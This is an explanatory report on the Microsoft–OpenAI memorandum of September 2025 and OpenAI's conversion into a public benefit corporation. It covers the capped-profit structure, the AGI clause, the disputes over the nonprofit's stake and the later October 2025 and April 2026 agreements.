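# The September 2025 Microsoft–OpenAI memorandum and OpenAI's restructuring

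## OpenAI's structure and Microsoft's rights before the memorandum

On 11 September 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, announced a non-binding memorandum on new terms for their partnership. Microsoft had been OpenAI's main backer since 2019. OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were also reviewing the plan because a charity controls the for-profit arm. The companies announced a binding contract on 28 October 2025, the day the restructuring closed, and revised it in April 2026.

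Many details of the earlier arrangements became public only in 2026, through a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission and Microsoft of helping it do so. Other terms are still known only from press reports citing unnamed sources, and some of those reports conflict.

### A charity in control, and a cap on returns

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab with no products or revenue. It aimed to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would benefit humanity. Its charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Donors gave it $137 million in cash, plus free or discounted computing. According to *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* (OpenAI, 2024), OpenAI's leaders had estimated by 2019 that building AGI would take about $10 billion.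 They did not expect to raise that much from donors.

In March 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, which OpenAI negotiated in advance with each investor. Anything above the limits belonged to the nonprofit. The limit for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected to set lower limits in later rounds.

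Suppose an investor put in $10 million under a 100-times cap, which limited the investor's total return to $1 billion. If the investment's share of profits totaled $400 million, the investor kept all of it and the nonprofit received nothing from that stake. If the share totaled $3 billion, the investor kept $1 billion and the other $2 billion went to the nonprofit.

The cap therefore mattered only if OpenAI succeeded on an enormous scale. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, made this point in a July 2019 email that GeekWire found among the court filings. She wrote that the cap was larger than 90 percent of public companies and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic".

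The nonprofit's board governed the company. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's duty to the charter came first, even at the expense of their own stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial interest in the company, and those directors could not vote on decisions where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict, including any decision to pay investors.

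David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, put the capped claims of all holders in OpenAI by 2023 at $275 billion, according to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). Microsoft's claim was $92 billion, about seven times the $13 billion it had invested. The nonprofit had a capped claim of $6.08 billion, a little over 2 percent of the total, and would also receive whatever remained after everyone else had been paid in full. From 2025, the investors' caps were due to rise by 20 percent a year, enough to double them in just under four years, which would increase the amount to be paid before the nonprofit received the remainder.

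Schizer appeared for one side, but GeekWire reported that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, confirmed the figures for Microsoft in his testimony. Under the old structure, the nonprofit's claim had no upper limit, but it came last, and the total that others could receive first was growing.

### What Microsoft had bought

Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). The 2019 investment came with the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, through Microsoft's Azure platform, and a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology. In 2020 Microsoft took an exclusive licence to GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. By 2023 it held an "exclusive" licence to use and sell OpenAI's technology generally, though OpenAI kept the right to sell the same technology itself. Microsoft could also place 20 of its full-time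 staff inside OpenAI, according to Piedmont Exedra's (2026) account of Nadella's testimony.

OpenAI also paid Microsoft a share of its revenue. The technology news site The Information reported in December 2024 that the rate was 20 percent, according to an excerpt in Slashdot's *Microsoft-OpenAI Deal Defines AGI as $100 Billion Profit Milestone*. Because the payments were based on revenue rather than profit, Microsoft received money even while OpenAI was making losses. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft corporate deals executive, testified that the company had collected roughly $9.5 billion in total from the relationship. The contract ran to 2030.

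### The AGI clause

Microsoft's licence excluded AGI from the start, reserving it for the nonprofit's mission. When Microsoft first invested, OpenAI wrote that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces that phrase to July 2019. The 2019 contract, which became public as a trial exhibit, defined AGI in nearly the same way as OpenAI's charter, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (techyes, 2026).

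Only OpenAI's board could declare that AGI had arrived, and there was no agreed test for AGI. After a declaration, Microsoft could keep using the models it already had but risked losing access to every later one. *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* (Ticong, 2025) explained that Microsoft also could not build AGI on its own from OpenAI's research. Microsoft therefore depended on OpenAI's judgement, despite having invested $13 billion in the company.

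According to documents that OpenAI distributed to investors and The Information reported on in December 2024, the 2023 agreement counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. Those profits came to about $100 billion. The systems had to be capable of earning that sum, but OpenAI did not need to have earned it already. Even so, the condition was far from being met. *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, published by The Decoder, pointed out that OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029.

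Accounts differ on how the number related to the board's power to decide that OpenAI had reached AGI. According to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Talks Deeper Tech Collaboration as OpenAI Eyes Google, Oracle Backing*, Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that either of two separate triggers would end Microsoft's access to new technology. One was the board's decision that OpenAI had reached AGI. The other was a business milestone, which OpenAI would meet by showing that it could repay its investors.

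A source told The Information, however, that Microsoft would receive everything OpenAI developed up to 2030, whether or not it was AGI. Musk's lawyer also suggested at trial that the 2023 deal had extended Microsoft's access to include AGI. But Piedmont Exedra reported from the same day's testimony that Microsoft gained rights to technology developed after AGI only with the 2025 restructuring. That account is more likely, because Microsoft spent much of 2025 negotiating for those rights.

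### Two plans for the nonprofit

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI announced that it planned to abandon the capped-profit structure. It needed more capital than it had foreseen, and it wrote that investors at that scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". The for-profit arm would become a Delaware PBC, and ordinary shares would replace capped claims in an exchange known as the recapitalization.

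Delaware created the PBC in 2013. A company that adopts the form names a social good when it incorporates, and its directors must then balance that purpose against the interests of shareholders and others the business affects. The purpose can be almost anything, and PBCs include the online education company Coursera and OpenAI's rival Anthropic. The argument over OpenAI was largely about who appoints the directors, which the PBC form does not determine.

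Under the December plan, the PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares at a value set by independent financial advisers, then hire staff and pursue charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. It would be rich but would no longer govern the company. A person familiar with the plan told Bloomberg that it would make the for-profit arm independent of the nonprofit (Ghaffary, 2025, *OpenAI finalizes $40 billion funding at $300 billion value*).

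Former employees and several charities petitioned the two attorneys general to block the change. On 5 May 2025 OpenAI reversed course and said the nonprofit would keep control. In *Evolving OpenAI's structure*, OpenAI (2025) attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and the offices of both attorneys general. Bret Taylor, who chairs the nonprofit's board, told reporters that the nonprofit would choose the PBC's directors, who at first would probably be its own board members. O'Brien and Beaty (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control* that he declined to say how large a stake the nonprofit would hold.

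After the reversal, OpenAI still planned to remove the profit cap. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote to employees that capped profits had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but made less sense "in a world of many great AGI companies". OpenAI would move to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". For investors, the May plan was much the same as the December one, because both replaced their capped claims with shares and required Microsoft to accept the exchange.

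### Why OpenAI could not restructure alone

Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board and, in Wetter's words, "zero voting rights", but it could block certain decisions. An internal OpenAI document of June 2019, which GeekWire described from the court filings, listed "Major Decisions" that needed the investors' approval, including changes to the company's structure, distributions to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Approval required a majority of the investors, weighted by how much each had contributed. Microsoft's first $1 billion made up 85 percent of the total, so no majority was possible without Microsoft. Wetter testified in a deposition that these rights covered turning the for-profit arm into a PBC.

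Delay also favoured Microsoft, because other investors had made their funding conditional on the change. OpenAI had raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, and in March 2025 it agreed a further $40 billion in a round led by the Japanese group SoftBank. Contracts from these rounds let investors recover some or all of their cash if OpenAI failed to become a PBC, according to a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times (2025). One person close to OpenAI told the Financial Times that raising "$40 billion under a capped profit structure is not achievable".

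Press accounts of the SoftBank condition vary, and some imply that the whole investment hung on it. The company's own filing is more exact. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) divides the money into two payments:

| Payment | If the recapitalization is done in time | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| December 2025 | up to $30 billion | $10 billion |

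The deadline for restructuring was the end of 2025 or, in certain circumstances, early 2026. SoftBank planned to pass up to $10 billion of the full $40 billion to co-investors, which is why news reports describe its own commitment as falling from $30 billion to $20 billion. Missing the deadline would have put up to $20 billion of the round in doubt, though OpenAI could have looked for other investors to fill the gap.

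### The negotiations of 2025

Fortune (2025) wrote when the talks with Microsoft ended that they had lasted nearly a year and had been the main obstacle to the restructuring. The two companies had meanwhile become competitors. OpenAI was selling to the same business customers as Microsoft and was planning its own data centres with SoftBank and Oracle. A senior Microsoft employee complained to the Financial Times that OpenAI's attitude amounted to "gives us money and compute and stay out of the way".

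The first issue was how many ordinary shares a capped claim was worth. In May 2025 Microsoft was offering to accept a smaller stake in exchange for access to technology that OpenAI developed after 2030. Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, advising OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion. The old structure suggests why each side preferred its own figure. Investors' capped claims were paid before the nonprofit received the remainder, so at a lower valuation those claims would absorb a larger fraction of OpenAI's value, and Microsoft could ask for a larger shareholding in return. By August the Financial Times expected Microsoft to end up with 30 to 35 percent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's restructuring stalls as talks with Microsoft over API access*.

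Nadella wanted to remove the AGI clause. OpenAI wanted to keep at least a weaker version, and a person involved in the talks described the clause as a mutual deterrent that OpenAI used as leverage. In 2025 the clause mattered mainly as leverage, because OpenAI was not close to declaring AGI under the $100 billion test, but Microsoft was planning its products around models it might one day lose access to.

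Under the cloud exclusivity terms, developers who built OpenAI's models into their own software could access them only through Azure. These sales made up about a quarter of OpenAI's $12 billion in annual recurring revenue. OpenAI also wanted to sell through Google's and Amazon's clouds. Microsoft resisted, and the two companies discussed a narrow exception for government customers.

They also disagreed about whether "access to technology" covered only finished models or also the methods OpenAI used to train them. The question became concrete in June, when OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, a start-up that made AI coding tools, and the companies could not agree whether Microsoft would have a right to Windsurf's intellectual property. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was considering a "nuclear option" of accusing Microsoft of breaking antitrust law. Axios' *Microsoft and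 OpenAI play high-stakes tug-of-war* (2025) judged the threat risky for OpenAI, which might itself face tighter government oversight as a result.

In July Altman and Nadella discussed the terms at a conference in Sun Valley, Idaho, and Bloomberg reported that an agreement could follow within weeks, but none did. In August the Financial Times reported that the restructuring would probably slip into 2026, past the deadline it ordinarily had to meet for OpenAI to receive the larger SoftBank payment.

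## What the memorandum of 11 September 2025 said and left out

A few weeks after those reports, on 11 September, the companies announced the memorandum in a three-sentence joint statement, which OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft each published online. They wrote that they had signed a "non-binding memorandum of understanding" for the next phase of their partnership, that they were still working "to finalize contractual terms in a definitive agreement", and that they had a "shared commitment to safety". They published neither the memorandum nor any of its terms, and Axios' *OpenAI and Microsoft reach tentative deal to revise partnership* (2025) reported that both declined to comment further.

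As Zeff (2025) explained in *OpenAI secures Microsoft's blessing to transition its for-profit arm*, such a memorandum records what each side expects and intends. It is not legally binding, so either company could still ask for different terms or refuse to sign a final contract. Until they signed one, the old contract applied, so OpenAI still owed Microsoft a share of its revenue and the AGI clause remained in force. Microsoft also kept its power to block the restructuring. The memorandum did not release SoftBank's larger payment either.

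The announcement did show that Microsoft was willing in principle to let the restructuring go ahead. Microsoft's shares rose 2.4 percent in after-hours trading. Brandon How's *OpenAI, Microsoft sign key agreement in for-profit restructure* reports that people familiar with the talks told the Financial Times they expected final terms by the end of the year. That would be just in time for SoftBank's ordinary deadline.

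### Bret Taylor's statement

The only official account of anything in the memorandum came from the chair of the nonprofit's board, who referred to the document in just one sentence. In *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*, Taylor (2025) wrote that, "as outlined in our non-binding MOU with Microsoft", the nonprofit would keep control and also receive an equity stake in the PBC. In the next sentence, he wrote that this stake "would exceed $100 billion". It is unclear from his wording whether the memorandum contained that figure or OpenAI had calculated it separately.

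Taylor promised the nonprofit a stake worth more than $100 billion but gave neither a percentage nor a valuation, so outsiders could not tell what fraction of the company it would own. Rajan (2025), in *OpenAI to share 8% of its revenue with Microsoft, partners*, calculated that $100 billion was about 20 percent of the $500 billion valuation OpenAI was then seeking in private markets, so 20 percent was the minimum at that valuation. The New York Times put the stake at over 20 percent, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft, OpenAI reach preliminary understanding on new partnership terms*. At the $300 billion valuation of the March funding round, $100 billion would have been a third of the company. The nonprofit eventually received 26 percent.

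An Associated Press report in Newsday (2025) said it was unclear whether the stake would be a controlling one. Owning a fifth of a company's shares would not normally give the nonprofit control, but it was also to choose the PBC's directors, which does not require a majority of the shares.

The rest of Taylor's statement described OpenAI's own plans, which he did not attribute to the memorandum. He wrote that the PBC's charter and governance would establish that "safety decisions must always be guided by this mission". This promise was narrower than the one in the existing company's operating agreement, which did not limit the mission's priority to safety decisions.

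Taylor also wrote that OpenAI was still working with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings. The two had written to the company six days earlier about ChatGPT's safety, after a teenager's suicide and a murder-suicide that each followed extensive use of the chatbot. Bonta's office would not comment on the new announcements, but told the Associated Press that it was "committed to protecting charitable assets for their intended purpose".

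Finally, Taylor announced that the nonprofit had opened applications for the first part of a $50 million grant programme. The grants were for community groups and other nonprofits working on AI literacy, community innovation and economic opportunity. The programme did not depend on the Microsoft deal, and its budget was 0.05 percent of the promised $100 billion.

### Terms known only from press reports

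On 12 September The Information reported that Microsoft would receive one-third of the restructured company and no board seat, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft to hold a third of OpenAI*. When the deal closed, OpenAI put Microsoft's holding at roughly 27 percent, or 32.5 percent before dilution from recent funding rounds. The pre-dilution figure is close to the reported one-third.

The Information also reported that OpenAI had told some shareholders it expected the share of its revenue going to commercial partners, mainly Microsoft, to fall from just under 20 percent in 2025 to roughly 8 percent by the end of the decade. OpenAI would therefore keep more than $50 billion in additional revenue through 2030.

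This was a forecast OpenAI gave investors while still negotiating, and The Decoder cautioned that the memorandum might not reflect it. The contractual rate did not fall. In announcing the April amendment, Microsoft (2026) wrote that OpenAI's payments would continue "at the same percentage", subject to a total cap.

News reports conflicted on the AGI clause. The Decoder reported that the clause would survive with changes that had not yet been disclosed. Quartz wrote that the agreement ensured Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology even after AGI. GeekWire wrote that it was not yet clear what Microsoft would get, but that it was hard to imagine a deal that left the issue unresolved. Neither company had published anything that supported Quartz's claim, although the October agreement later gave Microsoft rights to technology developed after AGI.

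The future of Microsoft's cloud rights was also unclear. In January 2025 the companies had replaced Microsoft's exclusive right to run OpenAI's computing with a right of first refusal, which let OpenAI buy capacity elsewhere if Microsoft chose not to supply it. The Wall Street Journal had since reported that OpenAI had signed a $300 billion contract with Oracle. The companies did not disclose whether developers would still have to go through Azure to use OpenAI's models. Axios' sources said only that each side had got enough of what it wanted to proceed.

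### The April petition and OpenAI's reply

Opposition to the restructuring began well before the memorandum. On 9 April 2025, when OpenAI still planned to end the nonprofit's control, a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to take legal action. Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025) reported that the coalition had about 60 members and was led by the San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity.

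In the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a coalition asked California's attorney general to halt the restructuring, establish the full value of the nonprofit's assets and transfer them to charities independent of OpenAI. It cited the 1990s, when California's regulators required nonprofit health providers that became for-profit companies to fund independent foundations.

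OpenAI replied to Bonta on 15 May, ten days after announcing that the nonprofit would keep control. The newsletter Obsolete later obtained the 13-page letter. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI argued that the coalition was attacking a plan that no longer existed. Under the new plan, it said, the nonprofit could appoint the PBC's directors and remove them at any time for any reason, and major decisions, including a sale of the company or a change to its mission, would need the nonprofit's consent. OpenAI added that the health-care cases were irrelevant because the nonprofit was not converting and those cases relied on a statute specific to health facilities.

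The reply refuted the claim that the nonprofit would lose all formal control. But the petitioners had also argued that formal control had already failed in practice. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, partly because it doubted his honesty about safety processes. Microsoft and OpenAI's staff, who had financial interests in the company, pressed for his return, and the directors who had opposed him resigned.

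OpenAI answered that there was "zero support" for the claim that employees had acted for money. It also pointed to five new independent directors, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower hotline. These changes may improve the board's decisions, but they do not show that the board could now enforce one that the staff and the largest investor opposed.

The two sides also disagreed about what the charity owned. The petitioners objected that in 2019 OpenAI had moved its staff, research and computing resources into the for-profit arm, but accepted that the structure was "technically acceptable" while the nonprofit controlled it. OpenAI replied that the nonprofit had received a capped stake worth the fair market value of what it transferred, based on an independent valuation, and the right to whatever remained after other claims. It said these interests were now the main charitable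 assets and that nobody had diverted them.

The coalition valued OpenAI's charitable assets at up to $300 billion in the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*. That was the valuation of the whole company, including investors' and employees' stakes, so it overstated what the nonprofit owned. OpenAI's definition was more exact on this point, but its letter put no value on the nonprofit's interests. The letter also didn't answer a complaint that in 2020 OpenAI had improperly dropped a commitment to open-source research from the nonprofit's stated purpose.

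The petitioners argued that the nonprofit was breaking the rules for tax-exempt charities because private investors stood to gain so much from its work. OpenAI replied that a charity may pursue its mission through a for-profit company it controls, citing the Mozilla Foundation, whose subsidiary makes the Firefox browser. The comparison is imperfect because the foundation owns that subsidiary outright, while the petitioners objected to the share of profits promised to outside investors. OpenAI also noted that Bonta's office had recently described tax status as a matter for the federal Internal Revenue Service.

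The petitioners also warned about Microsoft's influence, citing antitrust investigations in the United States and Britain. OpenAI responded that Microsoft had never controlled it and held no board seats. Microsoft had sent a non-voting observer to board meetings for less than a year, until July 2024. OpenAI's response was accurate about the board but omitted Microsoft's contractual power to block a restructuring.

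The last dispute was over price. In February 2025 a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, and the petitioners treated that figure as the assets' minimum value. OpenAI called the offer a sham by a competitor and said it was irrelevant because control was not changing hands. Zeff pointed out that the stake Taylor announced in September was still worth more than Musk's offer. The nonprofit would also keep control.

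OpenAI argued that it needed to restructure to raise money. It told Bonta that many potential investors had declined to take part in recent funding rounds because of its structure. It also argued that if it could not compete for capital, companies without a charitable mission would develop AGI instead.

### Whether the mission would still come first

A second group of critics accepted that the May reversal might be "a step in the right direction" but doubted that nonprofit control would be enough. Not For Private Gain (2025), a campaign whose signatories included former OpenAI employees and legal scholars, wrote to both attorneys general on 12 May. It compared the existing structure with the new plan, assuming that OpenAI added nothing to the default rules of Delaware law:

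| Safeguard | Existing structure | May 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the charitable purpose | Yes | No by default |
| Leaders have a duty to the charitable purpose that attorneys general can enforce | Yes | No by default |
| Investors' profits are capped | Yes | No |
| Most directors are independent | Yes | Unknown |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Yes | No by default |
| OpenAI will stop competing with, and assist, a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI | Yes | Unknown |

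The group's main concern was directors' legal duties. The PBC's directors would have to balance purpose and profit, whoever appointed them. If the nonprofit dismissed directors for favouring profit, their replacements would have the same duty and might reach the same decision. Only significant shareholders could sue to enforce the public purpose, and the group knew of no reported case of one doing so. The attorneys general could act against the nonprofit's board, but not directly against a PBC board that put profit first.

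Not For Private Gain therefore asked for a clause in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document, that would put the mission above all other interests. It also wanted either stronger powers for the nonprofit or another independent means of enforcement. OpenAI's letter three days later met part of this request by specifying that the nonprofit could dismiss directors. But OpenAI confirmed that the directors would have to balance the mission against other interests, the requirement that was the group's central objection.

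In August more than 100 people and organisations, including the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter asking OpenAI to disclose more about the restructuring, according to Encode (2025), an advocacy group. By the time of the memorandum, nonprofits opposing the deal had said OpenAI subpoenaed them in retaliation. OpenAI had accused them of being part of influence operations funded by its competitors, which they denied, according to The National CIO Review's *New Deal Signals Evolving Dynamics Between OpenAI and Microsoft*.

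### Objections to the $100 billion stake

The day after Taylor's statement, the consumer group Public Citizen urged both attorneys general to reject the plan. In its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* (2025), co-president Robert Weissman argued that $100 billion might be too little for giving up the profit cap. He proposed that the nonprofit receive at least the difference between $500 billion and OpenAI's estimated worth if it kept the cap. If OpenAI would be worth $350 billion with the cap, for example, the minimum would be $150 billion.

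This test is hard to apply because nobody can observe what investors would have paid for a company that kept its cap, but OpenAI's statement that its structure had driven investors away suggests that removing the cap added value. Weissman also treated the whole $100 billion as payment for the cap, whereas OpenAI had described the new shares as a replacement for all of the nonprofit's economic interests. By OpenAI's description, the payment for the cap alone was smaller than he assumed.

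He thought it even more important that the payment go to independent charities, because he believed the company already ran the nonprofit and that the nonprofit's grants would serve the company's interests. He added that the nonprofit would probably be the largest shareholder as well as the controlling body, leaving OpenAI accountable to almost no one else. Under the reported terms, however, Microsoft would be a larger shareholder, with a one-third stake compared with the nonprofit's roughly 20 percent. Still, holding shares would give the nonprofit a financial reason to favour the company's growth. Taylor had presented that financial link as an advantage, writing that the nonprofit's resources would grow with the PBC.

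## The binding agreement of October 2025 and its amendment in April 2026

Microsoft and OpenAI announced the October agreement on 28 October 2025, almost seven weeks after the memorandum. The joint announcement (OpenAI, 2025) lists the main terms but omits several of the numbers and definitions they depend on. Microsoft supported the restructuring, and OpenAI completed it the same day. That was two months before SoftBank's ordinary deadline, so OpenAI met the condition for the larger payment. Fortune reported that the agreement also lifted a restriction on raising capital that dated from the 2019 partnership.

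### What each side gained

Microsoft exchanged its capped claim for roughly 27 percent of OpenAI Group PBC, the new public benefit corporation. The companies valued the stake at about $135 billion, which implies a value of about $500 billion for the whole company. They gave the percentage on an "as-converted diluted basis", which counts every owner's interest, including employees', as if it had already become ordinary shares.

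Without OpenAI's recent funding rounds, Microsoft's stake would have been 32.5 percent. OpenAI sold new interests to other investors in those rounds, so the total grew while Microsoft's holding did not. For example, an investor with 325 of a company's 1,000 shares owns 32.5 percent. If the company issues 204 more shares to other people, the investor's stake falls to about 27 percent.

The exchange also removed the cap on Microsoft's return, although the shares Microsoft received can fall in value. Trial testimony later put the cap at $92 billion. That was a limit on what OpenAI would eventually pay out, so it is not comparable to the $135 billion, which was an estimate of what the shares were worth in October 2025.

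Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on all of OpenAI's future computing, and in return OpenAI committed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. The companies did not announce a period for this spending, and the value of the commitment depends on OpenAI's ability to pay. Foley (2026) reported in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that by the end of 2025 OpenAI accounted for 45 percent of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, or about $280 billion. She wrote that this worried some market watchers who doubted OpenAI's plans to become profitable.

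Microsoft kept most of its exclusive position in selling OpenAI's models to developers, who still had to use Azure to reach the models through an API, the interface that lets one program call another. OpenAI won an exception for US national security customers, whom it could supply through any cloud. It could also develop products with other companies, and these could run anywhere unless they were APIs, which had to run on Azure.

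The agreement also removed OpenAI's consumer hardware from Microsoft's licence and allowed OpenAI to release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, if they met capability criteria. The companies did not publish the criteria.

Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI had declared AGI, the resulting models would be subject to "compute thresholds". The companies gave no numbers, but wrote that the thresholds were much larger than the systems then used to train leading models. They would therefore have had little effect on models the size of those trained in 2025, but could matter as training runs grew.

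Microsoft's shares rose as much as 4.2 percent that day, as Ford and Ghaffary (2025) reported in *Microsoft to Get 27% of OpenAI, Access to AI Models Until 2032*. Anurag Rana, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, told them the most important term was the licence to models and products through 2032. Microsoft was relying on models from OpenAI and Anthropic for its Copilot assistants while it developed its own.

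### How the AGI terms worked

Under the old contract, a declaration by OpenAI's board was enough to trigger the AGI clause. The October agreement added a second step. OpenAI would still make the declaration, but an independent expert panel would have to verify it. Microsoft's rights would then end at different times:

- **Revenue share:** OpenAI would pay Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Ford and Ghaffary's sources put the rate at 20 percent and said that OpenAI could now pay more of the money later.
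- **Exclusivity:** Microsoft's licence would be exclusive, and Azure would remain the only cloud for OpenAI's API, until AGI.
- **Research methods:** Microsoft could use the confidential methods behind OpenAI's models until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
- **Models and products:** Microsoft could use these through 2032 whether or not AGI had arrived. The licence included models made after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", which the companies did not describe.

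The announcement gave no end date for the revenue share or the API exclusivity. According to VectorShift's summary of Microsoft's October 2025 earnings call, both last until AGI or 2030.

If OpenAI had declared AGI in 2028 and the panel had agreed, OpenAI would have stopped owing Microsoft a share of new revenue and could have sold its API through other clouds. Microsoft would have lost access to new research methods but would have kept the right to use OpenAI's models, including new ones, for another four years. If the panel had rejected the declaration, all of Microsoft's rights would have continued.

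The split between methods and models settled the earlier dispute over what "access to technology" covered. The models category generally includes a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training and uses to produce its answers), its architecture, and the code for running and fine-tuning it. Microsoft keeps these after its research rights end, so it can run a model on its own servers and adapt it.

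The 2032 date had an important exception, because the companies classed models "intended for internal deployment or research only" as research. On that wording, Microsoft's rights to a model that OpenAI kept for its own use would end when the panel verified AGI, or after 2030 at the latest. The 2032 date would therefore be worth less to Microsoft if OpenAI relied more on unreleased models.

The panel protected Microsoft against OpenAI declaring AGI for financial reasons. OpenAI had a strong incentive to declare early, because reaching AGI would have saved it a fifth of its revenue. But this protection depended on who sat on the panel and what test they applied. The companies disclosed neither the members nor the criteria, as The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out. They later confirmed that the contract defined AGI but did not publish the definition, so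 it is unclear whether the reported $100 billion profit test survived.

Both chief executives had doubts about the concept of AGI. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* noted that Altman had called it "not a super useful term" in August 2025, and that Nadella had been sceptical in February of companies declaring that they had reached it. Without a published test for AGI, outsiders could not predict when the payments might end or check the panel's decision.

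### The objection that the nonprofit gave up AGI

Critics of the restructuring saw the extension of Microsoft's licence past AGI as a loss to the public. OpenAI had promised that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". The campaign Not For Private Gain argued in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that excluding AGI from the licence had left OpenAI free not to commercialise it if that was best for humanity. The group wrote that OpenAI had created its for-profit arm in 2019 to pay for the goal of benefiting humanity, but had now made commercial success an end in itself. It acknowledged, however, that reserving AGI for the nonprofit might be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's hopes of a stock market listing.

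Taylor told Bloomberg that the nonprofit remained in control after the restructuring and now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". It no longer has to wait until investors reach their caps to receive most of its money. This answers the complaint that the nonprofit gained nothing, but it does not restore the choice to keep AGI off the market.

The nonprofit retains some influence over that choice. It appoints the PBC's directors, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release. It could therefore block the release of an AGI system it considered dangerous, but it has no comparable power to withhold a safe system solely on the grounds that investors should not profit from it. OpenAI might still keep such a system from Microsoft by never releasing it, since internal models count as research, but that would be a business decision for directors who must also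 weigh shareholders' interests.

The old right may also have been weaker than the objection implies. If the reported $100 billion test applied, Microsoft would have had access to extremely profitable models before OpenAI reached AGI, and the nonprofit could have reserved only later ones. Even so, the old contract allowed OpenAI to eventually withhold its most powerful technology from Microsoft, whereas the October agreement set a fixed date for Microsoft's access to end.

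### Amazon's investment and the February statement

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and partnerships. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion, and OpenAI planned to use 2 gigawatts of computing capacity built on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. Foley reported that Amazon's cloud division would be the only outside cloud provider to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing teams of AI agents.

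The same day, Microsoft and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that the news changed none of the October terms and that the October agreement had "always contemplated" partnerships like Amazon's. Microsoft's licence remained exclusive, and the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it stayed the same. Microsoft would also continue to receive a share of OpenAI's revenue from partnerships with other cloud providers, including Amazon.

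The most detailed passage concerned "stateless" APIs, for which Azure remained the exclusive cloud. In a stateless API, each request contains everything the model needs, and the service keeps nothing for the next one. A stateful service keeps memory, files or unfinished work between requests, which is useful for agents working on long tasks. Any stateless requests from the Amazon partnership would still run on Azure, as would OpenAI's own products, including Frontier.

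The companies presented this as the existing arrangement, but the October announcement had described Azure's API exclusivity without the word "stateless". The February wording did not bar Amazon from hosting stateful services built on OpenAI's models. It also suggests that the two companies needed to agree where Microsoft's exclusivity ended. Foley wrote that Microsoft "made some noises" about disputing the Amazon deal but took no legal action.

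### The April amendment

Two months later, on 27 April, the companies removed that boundary and allowed OpenAI to sell all its products through any cloud. Microsoft would remain OpenAI's primary cloud partner, and new products would appear first on Azure unless Microsoft could not support them and chose not to. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products still ran through 2032, but it was no longer exclusive.

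Microsoft also stopped sharing revenue with OpenAI. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its own revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap that the companies did not disclose. A declaration of AGI would therefore no longer end the payments, but OpenAI could stop paying before 2030 if its revenue grew quickly enough to reach the cap.

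| Term | Before October 2025 | October agreement | April amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Exclusive; later models at risk once OpenAI declared AGI | Through 2032, including models made after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032; non-exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to research methods | In dispute | Until verified AGI or through 2030 | No change announced |
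| Decision that AGI has arrived | OpenAI's board | OpenAI declares, panel verifies | No change announced |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Reportedly 20 percent of revenue, to 2030 | Reportedly 20 percent until verified AGI, over a longer period | Same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | Share of revenue | Share of revenue | None |
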